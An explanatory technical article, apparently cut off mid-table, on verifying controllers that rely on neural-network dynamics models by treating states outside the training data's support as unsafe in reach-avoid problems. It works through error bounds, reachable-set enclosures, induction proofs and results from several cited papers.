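# Treating departure from the training data as a safety violation when verifying learned dynamics

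## Learned dynamics, data coverage and reach-avoid problems

In control engineering, safety verification means proving in advance, by calculation, that a machine will not enter a dangerous state. The proof needs a description of how the machine moves. For a simple mechanism, engineers can derive the equations of motion from physics. For a drone in gusty air or an arm that handles soft objects, friction, slip and flexing make the equations hard to write, so engineers often fit a model, usually a neural network, to recorded data and use it to represent the machine in the proof.

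A neural network returns a prediction for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and a proof that relies on those predictions establishes little about the real machine. One remedy is for the verifier to treat any state that the data do not cover as a failure, just as it treats a collision. The verifier then works with an augmented unsafe set, which contains these states as well as the physically unsafe ones. Engineers apply this remedy mostly to reach-avoid problems, in which a system has to reach a target without entering a forbidden region on the way.

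### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers that fixes its present condition, for example three coordinates of position and three angles for a small drone. Time advances in steps. At step t a controller π takes in the state and outputs an action, uₜ = π(xₜ), and the plant moves to

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ).

The function f is the true dynamics, which nobody knows in full. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) splits f into a nominal part, which engineers know beforehand, and an unknown part, which they have to learn from data. The learned model g takes the same inputs as f, a state and an action, and estimates the next state. Its training data are recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state the plant reached next.

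Inserting the controller closes the loop, so f(x, π(x)) and g(x, π(x)) depend only on the state. When the controller is fixed, they can be written as f(x) and g(x). The controller and the learned model may both be neural networks, but a proof analyzes the actual controller that runs on the machine, while the model only stands in for the plant.

### Predictions where there are no data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes an affine function (a straight line or flat plane) on each. The outermost regions are unbounded, so whatever affine function training produced there extends indefinitely. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves for two-layer ReLU networks that, outside the training range, predictions along any direction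 from the origin quickly become linear. These predictions may well be good if the plant is close to linear there, but the plant may behave differently, as when a wing stalls or a tyre starts to slide. The predicted state doesn't show which is the case or how much training data supports it.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) uses the same geometry to explain an older finding that ReLU networks give arbitrarily high-confidence predictions far from the data. It also warns that the theorem about linear extrapolation covers only ReLUs. In measurements, a network using the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, diverged on both sides of the data, although the behaviour of a single unit suggests that it should flatten out on one side.

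Larger models have the same problem. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model on recordings of 200 simulated tasks. A world model is a network that predicts what a camera will show after each action. On the four tasks for which they plotted both coverage and error, the errors were concentrated where recordings were sparse, especially near the edge of the region the recordings visit. The predicted images look coherent even when they are wrong. For a maze whose layout is absent from the training data, the image may show the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a different maze.

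*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that has to avoid two regions. The training data contain no examples of the car entering one of them. When the researchers used the learned model to simulate steering into that region, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe position, so a safety analysis based on these predictions will rate a crash as harmless.

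### The support set and the error bound

The support set D contains the states, or state-action pairs, that an engineer judges the training data to cover. Everything outside D is unsupported. Some papers call D the trusted domain or the in-distribution set. In a proof, D is a given set, so every state or state-action pair is either inside it or outside it.

The error bound ε is a number for which

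‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ ≤ ε for every (x, u) in D,

where the double bars stand for the length of the difference. The inequality covers all of D, including the places between the recordings where nobody has measured f. It puts no limit on the gap outside D.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, show where such a number can come from. They build D as a union of balls round training points. At a training point one can compute the gap between f and g directly; call the largest such gap e. Away from the training points the gap can grow no faster than L per unit of distance, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the error f − g, meaning an upper limit on its slope. If every point of D lies within a distance b of some training point, then the gap nowhere exceeds

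ε = L·b + e.

In Knuth and colleagues' one-dimensional example, D is the interval [−1, 2]. With L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161, ε is about 0.186. L is hard to determine because it depends on the unknown f. They estimate it from additional samples, so the bound in their experiments holds only with a chosen probability.

Engineers can build D in many other ways, for instance from the density of the data or from the disagreement among several networks trained on the same recordings. ε is a separate premise because g can be inaccurate even inside D. For example, in *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a slippery patch under a simulated car, which made it move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

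### Reachable sets and their enclosures

Testing follows one trajectory at a time. A verifier instead starts from a whole set X₀ of initial states and computes where that set can go. Under the closed-loop model the reachable sets are

R₀ = X₀, Rₜ₊₁ = { g(x) : x in Rₜ }.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that the exact reachable sets of nonlinear systems are generally too hard to compute. The practical substitute is a reachable-set enclosure R̂ₜ, a simpler set, often a box, that contains every state the system could be in at step t. The enclosure is guaranteed to do so if R̂₀ contains X₀ and each R̂ₜ₊₁ contains g(x) for every x in R̂ₜ.

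The tool that Li and colleagues describe computes these boxes by breaking the closed-loop function into elementary operations and bounding each nonlinear one between two straight lines. For example, if the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, its output is at least 0 and at most 0.75(z + 1), the line joining its outputs at z = −1 and z = 3. Composing these lines through the whole network gives lower and upper limits for each coordinate of the next state. The resulting box is usually larger than necessary, but the tool can tighten it by splitting the input region into pieces and bounding each piece separately, handling tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor.

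Enclosures can only overestimate the model's reachable set, so if R̂ₜ misses the forbidden set, this proves that the model's true reachable set misses it too. An overlap is inconclusive, because the model may actually reach the forbidden set or the box may just be too loose.

### The reach-avoid problem

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) states the reach-avoid problem as two conditions on a system that runs for T steps, with a goal set G and an unsafe set A. The reach condition requires that, from every initial state, the system is in G at some step t ≤ T. The avoid condition requires that no trajectory is in A at any step from 0 to T. A can change from step to step, so it can represent a moving obstacle.

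A common variant ends the avoid condition on arrival: the system has to stay allowed until it reaches the target. In symbols, for every x₀ in X₀ there is a step t ≤ T such that

xₜ is in G, and xₛ is not in A for s = 0, 1, …, t.

With enclosures, a simple sufficient test is that R̂ₜ lies wholly inside G at some step t and R̂₀, …, R̂ₜ all miss A. A system can satisfy the definition and still fail this test, because different initial states may reach G at different times and never all be in it together.

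The unsafe set A contains only states that are already failures, such as collisions. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, distinguish these from states in which failure has become unavoidable. Their example is a robot that has jerked an open bag of sweets upwards too fast. Nothing has spilled yet, but no later action will prevent the spill. A proof of avoidance rules out such states without listing them, provided its horizon is long enough for the spill to occur.

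### A claim about the model and a claim about the plant

Every enclosure above is an enclosure for g. If the calculation succeeds, it proves that all trajectories of g from X₀ reach G without touching A. An engineer wants to know whether the trajectories of f do so, and the proof does not show this, however careful the arithmetic. The first code example that Li and colleagues give computes bounds for a small network over the interval [−1, 1]. The listing contains no training step, so the network has whatever weights the software assigned at the start. The bounds are still correct for that network. Nakamura and colleagues describe a similar limit for their own method, which offers an assurance only in the robot's "representation of the world".

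Suppose the recordings cover the two ends of a room but not the middle, and the target is at the far end. In the middle, the values of g are whatever training on the two ends happened to produce. The enclosures may still cross the middle in a few steps, miss every known obstacle and finish inside the target, in which case the verifier will certify the crossing. The certificate is valid for g, but a single step in the middle can invalidate it for the plant, because f may lead somewhere else entirely. Every later enclosure, including those back inside D, is then computed from the wrong states.

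Knuth and colleagues measured how far execution can diverge from the plan in this way. They compared two planners that both search for a route to the goal by growing a tree of trajectories under g. One ignores D, while the other keeps the plan inside D with a margin of ε and checks at each step that some action would bring the system back to the plan. They then executed the plans under the true dynamics f, which were available because all three systems were simulations, using a feedback controller to steer the system back towards the plan. The table gives the largest distance between plan and execution, averaged over the runs.

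| System | Runs | ε | Planner confined to D | Planner ignoring D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 70 | 0.215 | 0.099 | 8.746 |
| Quadrotor, six state variables | 100 | 0.134 | 0.003 | 10.59 |
| Robot arm, seven joints | 25 | 0.111 | 0.010 | 0.090 |

On the quadrotor, the baseline planner, which ignores D, had an average error of 4.289 without feedback and a larger one with it. The feedback corrections are also computed from g, and outside D they push the wrong way. In trials with obstacles, the quadrotor hit an obstacle while following one of the baseline's plans, and the arm hit a table while following another. The planner confined to D had no collisions in 500 quadrotor runs or 20 arm runs. The comparison does not isolate the effect of D, because the baseline also lacked the check for a corrective action. Still, the gap on the first two systems is very large, even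 though the baseline was also given a second model there, trained on more data, and only the smaller of the two errors was counted.

The same experiments show that keeping the plan inside D is not sufficient. On the two-dimensional system, with feedback switched off, even the plans inside D ended in an average error of 12.84. In the run that Knuth and colleagues plot, the system drifted to the edge of D, left it and diverged, although the path of g stayed inside. A guarantee for the plant therefore needs a further proof that uses ε to relate the path of f to the path of g.

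### A scalar system

A system with one state variable is enough to make the arithmetic visible. Let the closed-loop model be

g(x) = 0.8x,

with the controller already inserted, so that under the model the state shrinks by a fifth at every step. The support set is D = [−2, 2]. The system is physically unsafe when |x| is 3 or more. The plant follows

f(x) = 0.8x + d(x), with |d(x)| ≤ ε whenever x is in D.

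The term d(x) is unknown apart from its size, and outside D not even its size has a limit.

States with |x| between 2 and 3 are physically harmless but outside the training data. Starting from x = 2.9, the model gives 2.32 and then 1.856. A verifier that checks g against only the physical unsafe set will therefore certify every starting point with |x| ≤ 2.9, over any number of steps. This certificate proves nothing about the plant, because the premises allow the plant to move from 2.9 to 3.5 as well as from 2.9 to 2.32.

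## Adding unsupported states to the unsafe set

Treating every state outside D as unsafe removes certificates like the one for a start at 2.9. This changes the two sets that define the reach-avoid problem but leaves the learned model and the reachability calculation unchanged.

### The rewritten problem

Suppose first that D is a set of states, and write Dᶜ for its complement, which is everything outside D. The forbidden set becomes the augmented unsafe set

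A⁺ = A ∪ Dᶜ,

and the target shrinks to the part of it that the data cover,

G⁺ = G ∩ D.

The verifier now has to show that for every x₀ in X₀ there is a step t ≤ T such that

xₜ is in G⁺, and xₛ is not in A⁺ for s = 0, 1, …, t.

The sufficient test with enclosures becomes stricter in the same way. The enclosures R̂₀, …, R̂ₜ must all lie wholly inside D and not intersect A, and R̂ₜ must also lie inside G.

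Removing unsupported states from the target is redundant here, because the avoid condition also applies at the moment of arrival. It matters in versions where the avoid condition ends one step earlier, though even there an engineer can sometimes skip it. The model computes the arrival state from the state before it, so if that earlier state is in D, the prediction is accurate to within ε even when the arrival state is outside D. A drone that only has to touch the target may therefore arrive slightly outside D, but one that has to hover there must arrive inside D, because otherwise its next step would start from an unsupported state.

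In the scalar system, A is the set |x| ≥ 3 and D is [−2, 2], so A⁺ is the set |x| > 2. A path that starts at 2.9 now fails at step 0. The verifier still certifies every starting point with |x| ≤ 2, because the model's path from there shrinks towards zero and never leaves D.

Optimization methods need a number that shows how close a state is to a violation, and a margin function supplies it. Let ℓ_A(x) be the distance from x to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside that set, and let ℓ_D(x) be the distance from x to the edge of D, counted as negative outside D. The augmented margin is the smaller of the two:

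ℓ⁺(x) = min{ ℓ_A(x), ℓ_D(x) }.

A trajectory avoids A⁺ if this margin is positive at every step. For example, adding a wall to the scalar system makes x ≥ 1 unsafe too. At x = 0.5, the wall is 0.5 away and the edge of the data is 1.5 away, so the margin is 0.5. At x = −1.8, the nearest physical hazard is 1.2 away but the edge of the data is only 0.2 away, so the margin is 0.2.

The exact edge of D can be awkward to compute. Knuth and colleagues, whose D is a union of balls of radius r around training points, use a test that takes less computation. If a training point lies within r − ε of a state-action pair, then everything within ε of that pair lies inside D. In other words, r minus the distance to the nearest training point is never greater than ℓ_D.

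The two distances may also be in different units, such as metres to a wall and a score for how unfamiliar the situation is. Seo and colleagues track this uncertainty score as an extra state variable and multiply its term in the margin by a positive constant. The constant does not affect the margin's sign or the verdict that depends on it, but it can change which term is smaller and therefore which one an optimizer tries to improve.

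### States or state-action pairs

The training data may cover a state but not the action taken in it. For example, a car's log may contain thousands of kilometres of motorway driving but no emergency stop at motorway speed. The prediction depends on both the state and the action, so D should in general be a set of state-action pairs.

When the controller π is fixed, each state comes with exactly one action, and the pairs reduce to a set of states:

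D_π = { x : (x, π(x)) is in D }.

Suppose that the scalar model 0.8x came from the open-loop model g(x, u) = 1.2x + u with the controller π(x) = −0.4x, and that the recordings cover all states with |x| ≤ 2 but only actions with |u| ≤ 0.5. At x = 2 the controller outputs −0.8, which is outside the recorded range of actions. The pair (x, π(x)) is in D only when 0.4|x| ≤ 0.5, so D_π is [−1.25, 1.25], which is smaller than the recorded range of states, [−2, 2].

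If the controller may choose its actions freely, D limits the choice at each state to

U_D(x) = { u : (x, u) is in D }.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, count a state-action pair as in-distribution if the training data have at least a chosen density there. In the scalar example, the set of supported actions U_D(x) is [−0.5, 0.5] for every |x| ≤ 2. A controller that caps its output at 0.5 moves the model from 2 to 1.9, then to 1.78, and so on inwards, using only supported actions. The engineer can therefore recover the whole of [−2, 2] by changing the controller, without collecting more data.

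A state where U_D(x) is empty is also forbidden unless the task ends there, because every possible next action is unsupported. A supported action can therefore be unsafe because of the states it leads to. Kang and colleagues draw a small graph in which an agent has two actions, both well represented in the data, but one leads only to states with no well-represented action. Checking only the current state and action would permit both. Ruling out a state may leave the state before it with no permitted action, so the verifier has to repeat the check until nothing changes, which a value recursion does systematically.

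Support defined on states alone is enough if the recordings contain, at each covered state, every action the controller could choose there, or if they come from the controller that the engineer wants to verify. State-only support is especially misleading for world models. The simulated car of Seo and colleagues jumped to a safe position that was a familiar state, so a check on the predicted state would have passed. They therefore measure uncertainty on the transition.

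### A graph with two routes

A robot moves across a floor divided into cells. From the start, it can reach the target in two steps through cell c or in three through cells a and b. No cell contains a physical hazard. The training recordings cover every cell except c.

The verifier works backwards from the target. In the first round, it collects the allowed cells from which one step leads to the target. In each later round, it adds the allowed cells from which one step leads to any cell already collected. The table lists the cells it has collected after each round. The last column covers the case where the engineer has also deleted the recordings made in b.

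| Target within | No cell forbidden | c forbidden | b and c forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | target | target | target |
| 1 step | target, b, c | target, b | target |
| 2 steps | target, a, b, c, start | target, a, b | target |
| 3 steps | target, a, b, c, start | target, a, b, start | target |
| Verdict for the start | certified, two steps | certified, three steps | not certified |

Augmentation adds one step in the middle column, which would prevent certification if the deadline were two steps. In the last column, no allowed cell leads to the target, so the calculation stops at once. Only the file of recordings has changed, while the floor, the robot and its motors are the same.

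### Dangerous and unknown

If cell b had good data but contained a hole, the calculation in the last column would be identical. A "violation" in the augmented problem can therefore mean either that the plant would fail or that nobody knows what it would do. An engineer who reads every violation as a danger may redesign a sound controller when an afternoon of recording data in cell b would have settled the question.

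To separate the two cases, the verifier repeats the calculation on the graph, this time counting arrival in an unsupported cell as a success. If the start still fails, every supported route is blocked and the verdict is a real negative, provided the model is right on the supported cells. If the start succeeds, as it does here through c, the verdict is "unknown".

Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, build three verdicts into a complete verifier. Gaussian process regression fits a function to data and returns for each input x both a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near data and larger away from them. Jackson and colleagues assume a limit on how rough f can be over a bounded region X that they choose to model. Under this assumption, for each coordinate of the next state,

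|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) for all x in X

with probability at least 1 − δ, where β grows as δ shrinks.

They then divide X into cells and bound the probability that the plant moves from a cell q to a cell q′. If the predicted image of q lies inside q′ even after they shrink q′ by an error allowance on every side, the plant must land in q′ unless the actual error exceeds the allowance. This gives a lower limit on the probability of the move. If the image misses q′ even after they enlarge q′ by the allowance, they get an upper limit. If neither holds, the limits are 0 and 1, which provide no information. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite graph of states and actions in which each transition has a range of probabilities.

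A model checker, a program that tests such graphs against a formal requirement, uses these ranges to compute the lowest and highest probability that the plant completes its task for every cell. If the required probability is 95 percent, a cell is marked "yes" when its lowest probability is at least 95 percent and "no" when its highest is below 95 percent. All other cells are indeterminate. In a two-dimensional linear example, Jackson and colleagues fitted the model to 100, 500 and 2,000 recordings. With more data, the "yes" and "no" regions grew, and the indeterminate region shrank towards the one obtained with known dynamics. Some cells stayed indeterminate even with known dynamics because the grid was too coarse. Resolving an indeterminate cell may therefore require more data or only a finer grid.

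The machine should not be run whether the verdict is "no" or "unknown", but the distinction affects what the engineer does next. Keeping it seems to require little extra computation. In Jackson and colleagues' timings for a graph of 1,601 states, computing the images and error bounds took 482 seconds and the final model checking took 0.225 seconds, so almost all the work is common to the lower and upper limits. The distinction is less useful for a safety filter, which has to accept or replace an action immediately.

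### Absorbing failure states

The augmented avoid condition applies to the whole history of a trajectory, because a single unsupported state invalidates everything after it. Verifiers that work on a finite graph can store this history in one additional state. Whenever a trajectory enters A⁺, the verifier moves it to an absorbing failure state, meaning one from which every action leads back to the same state. The verifier then only has to check where the trajectory ends.

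Jackson and colleagues represent everything outside X by one absorbing unsafe state. They bound the probability of moving there from a cell by subtracting the bounds on the probability of remaining in X from one, which exchanges the upper and lower bounds. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the method for safety alone, explains that without the absorbing state, a trajectory that leaves the safe set and comes back would count as safe. This would include a trajectory that crosses the unrecorded middle of a room.

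The absorbing state brings back some of the ambiguity. In the 2022 method, a cell from which the plant is certain to leave X gets the verdict "no", even if the plant would reach the target outside X. X is the region that the engineers chose to model, not the support set, and it may contain large gaps in the data. The method allows the plant to enter these gaps, but they make σ larger and the verdicts less definite.

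A closely related construction in reinforcement learning sends exactly the unsupported pairs to a failure state. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) studies offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm uses a fixed set of recordings, without further trials, to train a controller to collect as much reward as possible. The method labels a state-action pair "known" if it can guarantee that the learned and true distributions of the next state differ by at most α in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. All other pairs are "unknown", including those where the model is right but no guarantee is available. In the modified model, an unknown pair leads to HALT, an absorbing state that gives a reward of −κ at every step from then on.

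The main theorem compares the modified model with the true environment. Let every reward lie between −R and R, set κ = R, and discount a reward k steps ahead by the factor γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. Write J(π) for the expected discounted total that controller π earns in the true environment and Ĵ(π) for its total in the model with HALT. Let τ be the first step at which π would take an unknown pair in the true environment, with γ^τ = 0 if it never does. If the distribution of starting states is known, then

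Ĵ(π) ≤ J(π) + 2γRα/(1 − γ)²,

Ĵ(π) ≥ J(π) − 2γRα/(1 − γ)² − (2R/(1 − γ))·E[γ^τ],

where E stands for the expected value. The upper inequality is the safeguard. HALT pays the worst possible reward for ever, so no unsupported region can turn out worse than the model assumed, and the model can overrate a controller only through its errors on known pairs. The last term of the lower inequality is the price of this pessimism. The model may badly underrate a controller that does well by going where the data do not.

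This is far from a safety proof. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, totals lie between −100 and 100. With an α of only 0.001, the model can already overestimate a controller's total by 19.8. The pessimism term is about 73 if the controller first takes an unknown pair at step 100, and about 1.3 if it does so at step 500. A late departure from the data therefore hardly affects the total, whereas in a reach-avoid proof it is as much a violation as an early one. α also cannot replace ε, because for a deterministic plant the total variation distance is 0 if the prediction is exactly right and 1 if it is off by a millimetre.

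In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and call a pair unknown if any two disagree by more than a tuned threshold. This drops the guarantee behind α, but the method still worked on simulated walking and running tasks. Without HALT, training on the learned model often improved the controller at first and then made it worse after a few hundred updates. With HALT, the controller improved almost steadily, and the model's estimate of the return never rose far above the true return. The coverage of the recordings still limited performance. When they came from random actions instead of a partly trained controller, the return fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on a one-legged hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on a four-legged robot.

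### Penalties and larger disturbances

An absorbing state makes every unsupported pair equally bad. A milder soft penalty leaves the predictions unchanged and subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the model's uncertainty, so a controller may cross an uncertain region if the gain is large enough. MOPO, which Yu and colleagues developed at the same time as MOReL, uses such a penalty. On 12 standard datasets, Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO, where 100 is the level of an expert controller. MOPO scored higher on all four datasets for the half-cheetah robot and lower on the other eight. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the scores do not show which treatment of unsupported pairs is better.

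However, a soft penalty is unsuitable for a proof, because the planner always returns a route and cannot report that none is certified. On the floor with two routes, suppose the planner picks the route with the lowest total, where each step adds 1 and each unsupported cell adds an extra λ. The total is 2 + λ through c and 3 through a and b, so the planner takes the supported route only if λ is greater than 1. After the engineer deletes the recordings in b, the totals are 2 + λ and 3 + λ, and the planner goes through c however large λ is, even though neither route is certified.

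A larger assumed disturbance outside D does permit proofs. Take the scalar system with ε = 0.2, and assume that beyond the edge of D the unknown term grows by at most L per unit of distance:

|d(x)| ≤ 0.2 + L(|x| − 2) for |x| > 2.

With L = 0.5, the next state has magnitude at most 1.3|x| − 0.8. This does not exceed |x| when |x| is at most 2.66, so the verifier can certify every starting state up to that limit, compared with 2 under the augmented unsafe set. With L = 1, the limit is 2.25. The gain comes entirely from L, which describes the plant where there is no recorded data, so the certificate is invalid if, for example, the tyre starts to slide at x = 2.1.

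The Gaussian process method of Jackson and colleagues refines this approach by using β·σ(x) as the disturbance. It leaves more of the state space usable than a hard boundary does, but its limit on the roughness of f has to hold throughout X, including the gaps. Knuth and colleagues need their Lipschitz constant to hold only inside D, and they note that it may be larger outside. Cao and Bansal adapt their safety filter while the robot runs, using estimates of the model's current prediction error instead of a fixed allowance. This also helps with errors inside D, like the one on the slippery patch.

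## Proving that the real system stays inside the data

Adding unsupported states to the unsafe set keeps the trajectories of the learned model g inside D, but a guarantee for the plant requires the trajectories of f to stay there too. Any argument for this looks circular because it uses g to show that the plant never leaves D, while the error bound ε holds only in D, so g is a reliable model of the plant only while the plant is there.

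Proceeding one step at a time avoids the circularity. To locate the plant at step t + 1, the proof applies the error bound at the plant's state at step t, having already shown that this state is in D.

### The induction

Suppose that the controller is fixed, so that D is a set of states, and that ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in D. The verifier computes enclosures as before but widens each one by ε:

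R̂₀ contains X₀, and R̂ₜ₊₁ contains every point within ε of g(x), for every x in R̂ₜ.

If R̂₀, …, R̂_{T−1} all lie inside D, then for every initial state in X₀, the plant's state xₜ is in R̂ₜ at every step t from 0 to T. The proof is by induction on t.

The claim holds at step 0 because R̂₀ contains X₀. Suppose xₜ is in R̂ₜ for some t < T. Since R̂ₜ lies inside D, so does xₜ, and the error bound applies at xₜ. The plant's next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ), is therefore within ε of g(xₜ). R̂ₜ₊₁ contains every point within ε of g(xₜ), so it contains xₜ₊₁.

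The argument never uses a value of f outside D. If the enclosures also miss A and the last one lies inside both G and D, the plant itself solves the augmented reach-avoid problem. The verifier can check all of these conditions by calculation except the error bound, which it must assume.

In the scalar system with g(x) = 0.8x and D = [−2, 2], let ε = 0.3 and X₀ = D. The widened enclosures are [−1.9, 1.9], then [−1.82, 1.82], and they shrink towards [−1.5, 1.5]. The plant therefore stays in D for any values of the unknown term d(x) within its limit.

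### A plant that drifts out

Without the widening, the conclusion can be false. The model maps [−2, 2] into [−1.6, 1.6], so no trajectory of g that starts in D ever leaves it. Suppose that the plant is

f(x) = 0.8x + 0.5.

The model's error is 0.5 everywhere, so ε = 0.5 is a correct bound. If both start at 0, the model stays there, in the middle of the data, while the plant moves to 0.5, 0.9, 1.22, 1.476, 1.681 and 1.845, reaches 1.976 at step 7 and leaves D at step 8 with 2.081. The gap grows because the plant keeps part of each earlier error and adds a new error of 0.5 at every step.

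The model's image of D comes within 0.4 of the edge, so a plant that starts in D stays there if the error is at most 0.4. With an error of exactly 0.4, a plant started at 0 approaches 2 and never passes it. The verifier can use the widened enclosures to detect a possible exit in advance. For a start at 0 with ε = 0.5, R̂₇ is [−1.976, 1.976] and R̂₈ is [−2.081, 2.081], so the verifier can't certify that the plant is still in D at step 8.

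### Continuous time

Some models predict the state's rate of change, ẋ, instead of its next value. The plant then follows ẋ = f(x), and ε limits the gap between the predicted and true rates in D. Without discrete time steps, the proof cannot use induction, so it considers the first moment at which the plant could leave.

Let h be a smooth function that is positive inside D, zero on its edge and negative outside. Its gradient ∇h, which we assume is nonzero on the edge, points inwards there. The strict inward condition is that at every point of the edge

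∇h(x) · g(x) > ε‖∇h(x)‖,

which means that the model's velocity has an inward component greater than ε.

Suppose the plant starts in D and later leaves. Let τ be its first exit time, the last moment up to which it has stayed in D. The state moves continuously, so x(τ) is on the edge. The edge belongs to D, so the error bound applies at x(τ), and the plant's velocity there differs from the model's by at most ε. The plant is therefore moving inwards at τ and is inside D immediately afterwards, which contradicts the choice of τ.

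The verifier has to check this condition only on the edge of D, because a continuous trajectory cannot leave D without crossing it. In discrete time, the verifier has to check every state the plant might occupy, because a single step can jump over the edge.

The inequality has to be strict. If it allowed equality, the plant could have zero velocity at x = 2 and still leave D along x(t) = 2 + t²/4. Limiting the slope of f across the edge would exclude this path, but would require an assumption about the plant outside D.

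### Two bounds that depend on each other

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, faced the same circularity with a vehicle that steers by camera. They knew the vehicle's linear equations of motion and learned only the map from an image to a position. This map is accurate near the positions in the training data, but its errors can steer the vehicle away from those positions.

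They write down one inequality for each direction of this dependence. Let m be the vehicle's largest distance from the training data during a run and η the largest perception error. While m is at most some radius r,

η ≤ S·m + R₀,

where R₀ is the largest error at a training point and S limits how fast the error grows with distance from it. The controller's response to errors gives

m ≤ m₀ + Φ·η,

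where m₀ is the distance the vehicle would reach with perfect perception and Φ measures how strongly the control loop amplifies perception errors. If SΦ is less than 1, substituting one inequality into the other yields

m ≤ (m₀ + ΦR₀)/(1 − SΦ).

The result is valid if the right-hand side is at most r. For example, S = 0.5, Φ = 1, m₀ = 0.2 and R₀ = 0.1 give m ≤ 0.6, so the first inequality must hold up to a radius of at least 0.6.

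The published proof treats the whole run at once, so it assumes that the vehicle stays within r while deriving that it does. Induction over the time steps removes this circularity. The state at each step depends only on perception errors from earlier steps, so a bound on the run so far limits the next state.

Dean and colleagues also construct systems that can become unstable as soon as SΦ reaches 1, so the condition is not overcautious for these systems. In their driving simulator, controllers designed with the condition kept the vehicle near the training data, while standard controllers drove it away from the data until perception failed.

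### Building a region with a margin

Knuth and colleagues turn the induction into a complete planning method for robots whose equations of motion are unknown. As before, D is built from balls of radius r, and ε = L·b + e. Their planner works inside the eroded set D_ε, the set of state-action pairs at least ε away from everything outside D.

Their test for a training pair within r − ε can only succeed if r is greater than ε. No point of D is farther than r from a training pair, so b ≤ r and ε ≤ L·r + e. This guarantees that ε is less than r when

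L < 1 and r > e/(1 − L).

With L = 0.1919 and e = 0.1161, from their one-dimensional example, any radius above 0.144 is large enough. If L is 1 or more, this formula cannot guarantee a margin at any radius, and the planner might have to combine many overlapping balls to cover the ε-ball around a single planned pair. The algorithm therefore reports failure when its estimate of L reaches 1. Otherwise it increases r until r exceeds ε, estimating L again for each new D because the error may change more steeply in a larger region. Before it starts, it discards training pairs with unusually large errors, which makes D smaller but also lowers ε.

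To estimate L, they draw batches of point pairs from D, calculate the slope of the error f − g between the points in each pair, and keep the largest slope from each batch. According to extreme value theory, the distribution of these maxima can approach a reverse Weibull distribution as the batches grow. This distribution has a finite upper end, which they use as the estimate of L. They test whether the distribution fits, then add an allowance so that the result is at least the true L with probability 0.975. For the two-dimensional test system, the upper end was 0.117 and the allowance was less than 0.001.

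The method needs two more constants of this kind, so the probability that all three estimates are high enough is 0.975³, or about 0.93. This figure is not the success rate of individual runs.

### Correcting the error at every step

A margin of ε absorbs the error of one step. To stop errors from accumulating as they did for the plant 0.8x + 0.5, the controller has to cancel each one before the next arrives. Knuth and colleagues use a model of the form

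g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)u,

in which the action enters linearly. Let the plan consist of states x₀, …, x_K and actions u₀, …, u_{K−1}, with xₖ₊₁ = g(xₖ, uₖ). During execution the plant is at yₖ instead of xₖ. The controller replaces uₖ with the action vₖ that solves

g₀(yₖ) + g₁(yₖ)vₖ = xₖ₊₁.

In the model, vₖ returns the system to the plan in a single step. Correcting every state variable at once requires at least as many action variables as state variables. A robot arm with a separate velocity command for each joint meets this requirement, but many vehicles don't.

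The planner has to know in advance that vₖ will exist, although it doesn't know yₖ. If yₖ is within ε of xₖ, then g₀ and g₁ differ from their planned values by at most L₀ε and L₁ε, where L₀ and L₁ are their Lipschitz constants. Let p be the norm of the pseudo-inverse of g₁(xₖ), which is large when actions have little effect. Then

‖vₖ − uₖ‖ ≤ cₖ, where cₖ = p(L₁ε‖uₖ‖ + L₀ε)/(1 − pL₁ε).

The planner rejects a step if the denominator is not positive or if a correction of size cₖ could exceed the machine's limits.

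By Theorem 1 of the paper, ‖yₖ − xₖ‖ ≤ ε throughout the plan if the correction exists at every step and the three Lipschitz estimates are high enough. The proof is again by induction. If yₖ is within ε of xₖ, the model would move from yₖ exactly to xₖ₊₁ under vₖ, so the plant arrives within ε of xₖ₊₁. The bound on the tracking error therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps. To avoid collisions, the planner only has to keep every planned state more than ε away from every obstacle.

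Theorem 2 covers the time after arrival. If every state within ε of x_K has an action that takes the model back to x_K, the controller can repeat this correction forever. The plant then stays within ε of x_K, so the ball of radius ε around x_K is forward-invariant. Since x_K is within a tolerance λ of the goal, the plant stays within ε + λ of the goal.

To extend its search tree from a state x, the planner samples an action u and discards it unless (x, u) is in D_ε. It then computes g(x, u) and keeps the new state only if a correction exists, no obstacle is within ε of the state, and a recorded state lies within r − ε of it. The last check is optimistic because a nearby recorded state doesn't guarantee that the new state has a usable supported action. The planner tests for one only when it tries to extend the tree from there.

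### How close the errors came to the bound

The table gives the largest tracking error in any simulated run with feedback, both for this planner and for the baseline that ignores D.

| System | Bound ε | Worst error, planner confined to D | Worst error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
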